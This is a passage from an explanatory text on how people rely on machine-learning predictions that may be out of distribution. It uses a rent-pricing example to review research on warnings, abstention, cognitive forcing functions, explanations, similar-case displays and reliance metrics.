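A warning that the user can dismiss quickly is less disruptive than withholding the prediction, but it is useful only if enough warnings are correct. Suppose that 50 of the agency's next 1,000 flats are out of distribution, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950. It gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 30 per cent of its warnings are correct.

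These alarms can still be worth having. With the costs above, reviewing a flat after a real alarm saves 20, because it costs 10 instead of an expected 30. Reviewing one after a false alarm wastes 5, because using the prediction would have cost only 5. The table compares this case with that of an agency that sees far fewer unfamiliar flats.

| Per 1,000 flats | 50 are OOD | 5 are OOD |
|---|---|---|
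| Real alarms | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 30% | 4% |
| Saved by reviewing real alarms | 800 | 80 |
| Wasted by reviewing false alarms | 475 | about 500 |
| Net result | gain of 325 | loss of about 420 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It is worth using when more than one alarm in five is real, and that share depends on how common OOD cases are as well as on the detector. If only 5 flats in 1,000 are OOD, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to about 1 per cent for 29 per cent of alarms to be real again.

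### Alarms that people stop answering

The gain of 325 also assumes that the agent reviews every flagged flat. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false. People may then respond to alarms more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

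Graded alarms are one possible remedy. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested them with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. They had five seconds per alert to decide whether to order a repair and could not inspect the container. Every system gave 68 alerts, but some divided them into levels, and the students knew how often the alerts at each level were right.

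| System | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed about the same number of faults with every system.

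Ignoring the weaker alerts was reasonable in this experiment. An unnecessary repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty, so acting on an alert made sense only if it was more likely than not to be real. The agency loses much more from an error than from a review, so it would want its staff to respond to alerts that are real 30 per cent of the time. The students ignored about three quarters of the yellow alerts with about that reliability. The experiment does not show whether they would have responded to more of them if missed faults had carried a larger penalty.

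People may also respond better to an alarm if they can check it. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey report in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* that information for checking whether an alarm is genuine has helped reduce the cry-wolf effect. When they made checking more burdensome, graded alarms were no better than ordinary ones.

In hospitals, this problem is called alert fatigue. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which large numbers of alerts made clinicians substantially less likely to accept them. But the share of alerts that clinicians override is hard to interpret on its own, because someone who could perfectly distinguish the 40 real alarms from the 95 false ones would still override 70 per cent of all 135.

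False alarms affect people differently. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false warning were slower to move over for a later emergency vehicle, but those who had received two were no slower than those who had received one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that when the risk was high, people using a system prone to false alarms checked more often, whether or not an alarm had sounded.

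### Telling people that the model has abstained

Software that abstains can display a notice that it has done so, and it can also show the prediction it would have made. Bondi and colleagues tested both options with 198 people, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred to people because its predictions were too uncertain. A quarter of the photographs appeared with no message, a quarter with a message that the model had deferred, a quarter with the model's prediction, and a quarter with both the message and the prediction.

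People were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent when they learned only that the model had deferred to them. On average, revealing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this, and they warn that the results may not hold for other tasks.

The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to make the same mistakes. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, and seeing its prediction alone raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, more people could change their minds, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points. At those rates, revealing a prediction helps only if its chance of being right is above

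8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1) ≈ 63 per cent

The researchers had chosen photographs so that the model was right on half of them. But even across all the test photographs the model deferred, it was right on only 58 per cent, so withholding its predictions would still have been better.

Abstaining is riskier when software withholds only part of its output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. The clinicians judged three cases without AI and then six with a model that rated the likelihood of each condition. About half of the clinicians saw every rating. For the others, the software replaced the wrong ratings, and a few right ones, with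 a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the conditions whose ratings were withheld or, for clinicians who saw every rating, would have been.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's rating, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

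Withholding the ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing rating as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that a missing rating was not evidence either way. Or the ratings still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

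The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase in missed treatments. The order doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups with AI, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which ratings to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which ratings were wrong, so it would probably prevent less harm.

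### Whether people still follow the advice they get

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people lose interest in an AI adviser that sometimes gives no advice. In their study, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when this was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, which the researchers picked at random. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions.

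Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes abstained accepted 53 per cent of the final advice, while those who had received advice every time accepted 38 per cent. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68 per cent with abstention and 73 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not explain who responded well to abstention.

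The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 57 per cent of it early on and 41 per cent later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted 61 per cent early on and 67 per cent later. The researchers attribute the effect to reduced mental effort, but in their analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

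All the advice in this experiment was good, so accepting more of it could not make decisions worse. If software abstains on some unfamiliar cases but fails to recognise others, people who are more willing to follow its advice will also accept more of its mistakes.

### Giving people the hardest cases

Organisations that process many cases often let a model decide most of them and send the rest to people. Some systems defer to a person whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. Others also estimate how likely the person is to get the case wrong. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system could cut the time spent looking for animals in photographs from about 302 hours a month to 3 by deferring only 1 per cent of the photographs.

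Good evidence supports the objection that deferring cases leaves people with the hardest ones. Individual volunteers had correctly classified about 96 per cent of a broad set of Serengeti photographs, but participants who saw only deferred ones, with no message, were right 58 per cent of the time. On deferred photographs that the model got wrong, people did no better than guessing when they didn't see its prediction, and seeing it made them do worse. Deferring such cases may still be right when the model is no better than people, since having no prediction can be better than having a poor one, but it does not ensure a good decision.

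Deferral can also affect how people perform by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that deferred about 10 per cent of a set of chest X-rays. Only 3 per cent of the training images belonged to the rarer class, but the systems deferred 38 to 48 per cent of the test images in that class. A reviewer would therefore see a much larger share of rare cases than a doctor normally does.

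Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones, without feedback. Participants correctly identified 79 per cent of the smooth galaxies when a tenth of the pictures were smooth, 72 per cent when half were, and 62 per cent when nine tenths were. They were also worse at recognising non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. The researchers suggest that people expect a fairly even mix and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. When the mix was uneven, people who switched to the other answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong.

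The cost of a review therefore depends on which cases the software defers. If the agency tests its staff on an ordinary mix of flats, it will probably underestimate how often they misprice the flats the software sends them. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether this helps.

### What people infer when there is no warning

If some predictions carry a warning, users may treat the others as guaranteed, which would be a mistake even with a good detector. In the example with 50 unfamiliar flats, 865 of the 1,000 predictions have no warning. If the software is wrong about 30 per cent of unfamiliar flats and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, about 46 of those 865 predictions are wrong. Only 3 of these errors are on unfamiliar flats that the detector missed. The rest are errors on ordinary flats, which the detector is not designed to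 catch.

Human-factors researchers sometimes use "reliance" more narrowly to mean this trust in silence, and "compliance" to mean responding to an alarm (*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*). The experiments in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) suggest that misses reduce people's trust in silence, while false alarms reduce both that trust and the response to alarms. But a miss can make people more careful only if they find out about it, and a letting agent may never learn that a price was wrong.

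There is little direct evidence that warnings on some predictions make people trust the rest too much. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that some of their relatives think an AI model could refuse to make a wrong prediction, but this is only an anecdote. Two experiments give some reason to doubt that warnings have this effect. In the medical search experiment, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers were, if anything, more careful with the unhedged ones. In the finance experiment, occasional abstention did not significantly raise the self-rated experts' confidence in the advice they received. Neither experiment used OOD warnings, so the question remains open.

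It is plausible that people ignore general disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes", but this claim lacks direct experimental support. Users' general awareness that AI can be wrong may not protect a company legally. According to Marai and colleagues, a German court held Google liable in 2026 for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users already knew not to trust such information blindly, because nothing in the content had indicated that it was unreliable.

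Warnings about a particular case have better support. For example, people's estimates improved after they saw a message about unusual feature values. The software could display "Our records contain no flats above 120 square metres" only for flats above that size, such as the 250-square-metre one. This may not be enough, since Chiang and Yin's participants knew about the shift and still relied more on the model.

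## Getting users to judge the case themselves

A designer can change what the user has to do instead of adding percentages, hedges or warnings to the software's message. The letting software could prompt the agent for her own estimate before showing its figure of 4,150, show how it calculated that figure, or show her the most similar flats in its records. The agency could also train her to spot the software's mistakes.

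### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think about the case. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in a study of 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

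Each person used two versions of the interface. Some versions had no AI, and some showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others put an obstacle in the way:

- people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how people did at finding the right ingredient.

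| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance, but people who faced them still caught far fewer of these errors than people who had no AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another.

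These were ordinary errors that the researchers had planted, not the result of a distribution shift. In each one, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, which was visible in the photograph, so people who stopped to look had a good chance of finding it. By contrast, an agent who has never let a very large flat could fail to arrive at 2,980 even after thinking for much longer.

Having to click a button to see the AI's advice may also do too little to deter people who don't know the answer. In most of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants had to request the AI's advice, and access to it still nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers.

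### What the extra effort costs

The obstacles did not significantly change accuracy over all meals. They added 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which should have raised the total by almost 5 points. The total rose by only 1, so people must have lost roughly 5 points on the meals where the AI was right. At those rates, an obstacle helps only if the AI's chance of being wrong is above

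5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21 per cent

The threshold is rough because the loss comes from rounded averages, but it suggests using obstacles selectively. If the agency's software is wrong about 5 per cent of ordinary flats and 30 per cent of very large ones, it should ask for the agent's own estimate only on the large ones. This would also save time, since a 30-second wait on each of 300 flats takes two and a half hours. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using obstacles only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The experiment did not test this approach, which depends on software that can identify those cases.

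People also rated the versions with obstacles as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the versions that showed the advice immediately. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but these differences were not significant. However, people who liked and trusted their version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so a designer who chose an interface by user ratings could leave people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can also increase mental effort and reduce performance.

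The benefit may depend on how much a person enjoys thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into halves by this trait. In the upper half, obstacles reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 77 to 57 per cent. In the lower half, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that obstacles could widen the gap between the two groups.

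The evidence that obstacles widen the gap between the two halves is mixed. When the AI was wrong, obstacles helped both halves find the right ingredient, by 21 points in the upper half and 17 in the lower. The halves differed more clearly on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Only the upper half improved significantly on it. The upper half also trusted and liked the obstacles less, so the people who gained most may be the first to ask for them to be removed.

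### Explanations that make any answer more convincing

Showing people the reasons for a prediction seems a gentler way to make them think about it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that found explanations helped, the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, even if they hadn't understood the explanations.

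The researchers therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of verbal reasoning. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 participants. The explanation was a highlighted passage that supported the answer for reviews, and a short written argument for LSAT questions.

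On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. On beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If an explanation highlights a glowing first sentence, for example, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

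Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, feedback a letting agent does not get.

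The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The reviews came from the same collections as the AI's training data, so the experiment did not test how people handle errors on unfamiliar kinds of data.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. The study gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing piece. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced that answer. They could change their own answer at each step.

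| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy stayed well below the 76 per cent that the interface showed for the AI. The more confident they had been in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting one. Answering first may therefore make people less likely to take good advice as well as bad, but this experiment could not test that because it had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately.

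### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such results may occur because people decide that checking is not worth the effort, rather than because they are incapable of using explanations. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives them little reason to change that decision.

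Participants in a maze task had to say which of four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Following a marked path through a maze that size takes much less searching than solving it. When the researchers gave the same path in words instead ("left, up, right"), it was much harder to check, and over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation.

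Another version changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. This was a small exploratory test, and real software can't highlight its own mistakes this way unless it can detect them. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance in the mazes, which is consistent with the researchers' account.

An explanation is therefore likely to reduce over-reliance when it exposes errors and makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Even then, the user must think the check worthwhile. Suppose a wrong rent costs the agency 100 and a full review costs 10, as before, and the agent thinks the software is wrong about 5 per cent of flats. Following it without checking costs 5 on average. If checking the explanation takes effort worth 8 and always reveals an error, checking every flat and reviewing the wrong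 ones costs

8 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.5

so she will not bother. If the check costs only 2, the total is 2.5 and checking makes sense.

This calculation also shows why unfamiliar cases are difficult. The agent uses the error rate she expects, not the real one, to decide whether to check. If a long run of good predictions has convinced her that only 1 per cent are wrong, she expects following the software to cost 1 and even the easy check to cost 2.1, so she doesn't check. But for very large flats, 30 per cent of predictions are wrong, and following the software costs 30.

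### Two kinds of written argument

A later experiment with LSAT questions partly fits this account. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60 per cent of those answers were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right overall | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
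| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's own explanations helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. People who saw these explanations were the only group that did better than the AI alone. A written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a visual puzzle, so the explanations may have reduced the effort of checking.

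That does not explain why the expert explanations helped less. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which one of the researchers had written the arguments supporting wrong answers. One possible explanation is that a short argument written to sound convincing may hide a mistake that an AI's own reasoning would expose. Each group had just 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, so one of them may be a copying error. The separate comparisons of accuracy still clearly favour the AI's explanations.

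None of these experiments tested explanations under distribution shift, where an easy-to-follow explanation may not make the answer easy to check. For the 250-square-metre flat, the software could display "400 + 15 × 250 = 4,150". The agent could quickly check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, because the error lies in applying the formula to a flat that large. To catch the error, the agent needs evidence about whether the formula holds for this flat. Showing people a formula can even make them worse at correcting its errors, as it did in the New York flats experiment.

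### Showing the most similar past cases

The training data can provide such evidence. For the large flat, the software could list the five most similar flats in its records. All five would measure between 119 and 120 square metres and rent for about 2,200. The agent would see that the software has no records of flats that size, and that its prediction is almost twice any rent on the list.

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested a display of this kind in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*. Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three kinds of abnormal beat. They had help from a neural network that was right 98.3 per cent of the time overall, but only about 70 per cent on the two rarest kinds.

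The software found similar heartbeats by comparing the network's internal representations, as some detectors of unfamiliar cases do. It retrieved the 50 closest training examples, showed how many belonged to each category, and overlaid the selected ones, so that similar heartbeats nearly merged into one line and varied ones formed a tangle. For comparison, participants also used a more conventional display, which gave the network's probability and highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that had influenced it.

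Participants agreed with 73 per cent of the wrong predictions when they saw the conventional display and 48 per cent when they saw similar cases. Agreement with right predictions did not fall; it was 64 per cent with the conventional display and 70 per cent with similar cases. This is better than the result with obstacles, which seem to have led people to reject some good advice. But the percentages for wrong predictions come from only 56 judgements per display, and the paper reports no significance test for them.

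Participants' comments suggest why seeing similar cases helped. With the conventional display, half of them began to give the right answer, then talked themselves out of it after seeing the network's wrong one. The similar cases let them compare the heartbeat with examples from each category and look for features they knew from their training. When the prediction was wrong, they often said they would want more information about the patient rather than rejecting it outright. A tool that let them alter the heartbeat and watch the prediction change did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further. Interactive explanations similarly failed to help people judge young defendants.

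The test heartbeats came from the same collection as the training data, so they were not strictly OOD. But the network had rarely seen some kinds of heartbeat, and the display had a serious weakness for these. When the cases it showed as similar looked nothing like the heartbeat, participants were puzzled and did not consider that the training data might contain too few examples of that kind.

The design may have contributed to this. A search for the 50 closest cases always returns 50, however far away they are. The display ranked them by similarity but did not show how similar they were, because the researchers thought physicians would find a distance between internal representations meaningless. Floor area is easier to understand, so the letting agent has a better chance of noticing the gap. For images and heartbeats, a designer would probably have to state plainly when even the closest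 match is unusually distant.

### Teaching people about the model

Teaching users about machine learning could in principle help them with every case, without adding a step to each one. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this approach with non-specialists in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Citing their work, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists knowledge of AI among the factors that shape how people rely on it. A lesson may change reliance without improving it. To be useful, it has to make people reject more wrong predictions without rejecting too many right ones.

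In the fake-review experiment by He and colleagues, practising on the AI's mistakes made people rely on it less, but no more selectively. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38 per cent of the time before the practice and 30 per cent afterwards. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64 per cent of the time before and 61 per cent afterwards.

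Their accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. The drop was statistically significant, although the overall changes in reliance were not. Tiredness may explain some of the drop, because the session took about 51 minutes on average and the second set of reviews came at the end.

The lesson was also meant to reduce over-reliance, but these participants already trusted the AI too little. They guessed that it was right on about six of every ten reviews, when it was right on eight. Designers should therefore find out whether users over-rely or under-rely on a model before deciding what to teach them.

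The order of the examples may also matter, though the differences between the orders were not significant. People who saw the AI's worst failures first switched to its answer 39 per cent of the time before the practice and 29 per cent afterwards. Of the 60 people who saw its successes first, 14 later matched or beat the AI's accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw its failures first.

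He and colleagues designed the lesson with out-of-distribution cases in mind, but the test reviews came from the same collection as the practice reviews, so the experiment cannot show whether the lesson would help with unfamiliar cases.

In two loan-approval experiments with 281 and 248 people, He and colleagues used analogies to explain an AI's stated accuracy, but these also failed to improve reliance. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability, which explaining the AI's accuracy does not correct.

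The physicians in the heartbeat experiment needed a narrower lesson. They understood why the similar cases had looked odd when the researchers told them, after the session, that some kinds of heartbeat were rare in the training data. Suresh and colleagues recommend giving users this information at the start. For the letting agent, the lesson could be that the software has no records of flats above 120 square metres, so its prediction is a guess when the similar flats it lists are all much smaller than the one in question. No one has tested whether such a lesson, combined with showing similar cases, helps people catch errors on cases outside the training data.

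## Testing the interface on cases the model does not fit

The letting agency could test its chosen display by counting the mistakes agents make with it on a sample of recent flats. The result would mostly describe cases where the software was already reliable, because an ordinary sample contains few flats unlike those in the software's records.

### How an average hides the problem

Suppose letting agents must judge whether an owner's asking rent is too high, a yes-or-no question. Working alone, they answer correctly for 70 per cent of flats, whether or not the flats resemble those in the software's training data. The software answers correctly for 90 per cent of flats that resemble its training data and 50 per cent of those that don't. An agent who can tell the two kinds apart should follow the software on the first kind and keep her own answer on the second.

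| Flats in the test | Always following the software | Ideal switching |
|---|---|---|
| Half are OOD | 70% | 80% |
| One in ten is OOD | 86% | 88% |

When half the flats are OOD, agents who switch ideally get (90 + 70) / 2 = 80 per cent right, 10 points more than agents who always follow the software. When one flat in ten is OOD, the gap shrinks to 2 points, but agents who always follow the software still get half of the OOD flats wrong.

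A gap of 2 points is hard to detect. If one display led agents to follow every prediction and another led them to switch perfectly, the agency would need about 4,400 decisions with each display for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference. If it tested only OOD flats, agents would score 50 per cent with the first display and 70 per cent with the second, and about 90 decisions with each would be enough. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, so the agency would need more if each agent makes many of them.

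### Setting up the test

A test that can reveal the problem has six steps.

1. The designer chooses shifts that the software is likely to meet and collects cases with known answers. The agency could use flats above 120 square metres, flats in a district it has just entered, and lettings from after a rent cap.
2. The designer randomly assigns agents to the new display, the current display or no advice.
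3. Agents answer each case before they see the prediction and again afterwards.
4. OOD cases come after a run of familiar ones, so that agents have had time to build up trust.
5. The designer scores each decision by what it would gain or cost the agency.
6. The designer reports results for familiar and OOD cases separately.

The no-advice group shows how people would have answered without the model's advice. In the pretrial experiment, this group's answers cast doubt on the idea that people were better at spotting the model's errors about young defendants.

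Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the advice. If the finished software will show its prediction immediately, the test should include another group that sees it immediately. The designer can then compare that group's final answers with those of the no-advice group.

After release, the agency can withhold the prediction for a small random share of flats, where this is safe, and compare decisions made with and without it once the outcomes are known. It should also repeat the test when developers update the model or a detector finds a shift. Agents may also have started checking less after months of good predictions.

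### What the usual measures mix up

The table lists the main ways researchers measure reliance. It uses the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing*, but reverses the last two so that they count errors.

| Measure | Calculation | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the model's, as a share of all answers | Following the model, and reaching the same answer alone |
| Switching | Changes to the model's answer, as a share of cases where the first answer differed from it | Changes for the better, and changes for the worse |
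| Over-reliance after a right first answer | Changes to the model's answer, as a share of cases where the person was right and the model wrong | Poor judgement, and a sensible bet that failed |
| Under-reliance after a wrong first answer | First answers kept, as a share of cases where the person was wrong and the model right | The same two things |

Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed reported agreement and 8 reported switching. About half used the measures that depend on the person's first answer. Those measures leave out cases where the person and the model start with the same wrong answer.

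*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that accept-or-reject measures come from studies of models that predict a single label, and that appropriate reliance on language models is harder to measure. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer about tenancy law may accept the rule about written notice but look up the notice period, so a designer would have to score reliance on each claim separately.

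To see how the measures behave, suppose agents judge 100 familiar and 100 OOD flats. If, within each kind, the agents' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the agents initially disagree with the software on 34 familiar flats and 50 OOD ones. The table compares ideal switching with the results of two imaginary displays.

| | Ideal switching | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software in the 34 familiar disagreements | 34 | 22 | 34 |
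| Follow the software in the 50 OOD disagreements | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Right overall | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Right on familiar flats | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Right on OOD flats | 70% | 65% | 58% |
| Agreement | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Switching | 40% | 40% | 76% |
| Over-reliance after a right first answer | 17% | 31% | 67% |
| Under-reliance after a wrong first answer | 36% | 50% | 14% |

Agreement and switching are the same for display A as for ideal switching, although display A's users make more mistakes. The other two measures differ, but neither is zero even for the ideal agent, because she follows the software on every familiar flat, including a few where she was right and it was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the ideal as people always keeping their answer when only they are right and always switching when only the AI is right, which nobody could do without knowing the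 correct answers.

Displays A and B have the same overall accuracy, but one may still be better for the agency. If a mistake costs 100 on a familiar flat and 300 on an out-of-distribution one, mistakes cost about 12,200 in total with display A and 13,600 with display B.

### Comparing people with the best they could have done

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to score decisions that avoids asking for the impossible. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the model's, and calculate four average payoffs:

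- the baseline, R₀, from always choosing the person's answer or always choosing the model's, whichever is better
- the benchmark, R, from choosing the answer more likely to be right, given everything on the screen
- the payoff that people actually achieve, B
- the payoff, Rᵐ, of someone who follows the model as often as people do but picks the best cases for it.

In the example with an even mix, each right answer is worth one point. The baseline is 70 per cent and the benchmark is 80 per cent, if the only useful information on the screen is whether a flat is familiar. Agents who are right 74 per cent of the time therefore capture

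(B − R₀) / (R − R₀) = (74 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 40 per cent

of the possible gain. The missing 60 per cent can come from two sources:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. With display A, agents follow the model in 34 of the 84 disagreements, which is the right number, but 12 of those are OOD flats, so all of their loss is discrimination loss. With display B, they follow it in 64 disagreements, made up of all 34 familiar flats and 30 OOD ones. That is the best choice of cases for someone who has to follow the model 64 times, so all of their loss is reliance loss.

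Users of display B could improve by following the software less, and showing them its actual accuracy on large flats might persuade them to. Users of display A need a clearer sign of which flats are unfamiliar to the software, because general caution would not help them.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' study, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even choosing ideally between their own answers and the AI's would have gained almost nothing over always following the AI. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people with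 AI outperforming the AI alone, whatever the display.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. The original analysis found no clear difference between people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and people who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

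The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If an analyst treats each flat as unique, the data appear to show whether the agent or the software will be right, and the benchmark comes out too high. Grouping similar flats gives a lower and safer estimate. The method also works better for choices between two answers than for quantities such as rent, where an agent can settle on a figure between her own and the software's.

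People who reason well may still fall short of the benchmark, because the ideal decision-maker knows that the software is right about only half of the OOD flats and an agent may never have learned this. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions and concluded that only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim. Designers can still use the gap to measure how much a better display could improve decisions.

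### Making the advice worse partway through

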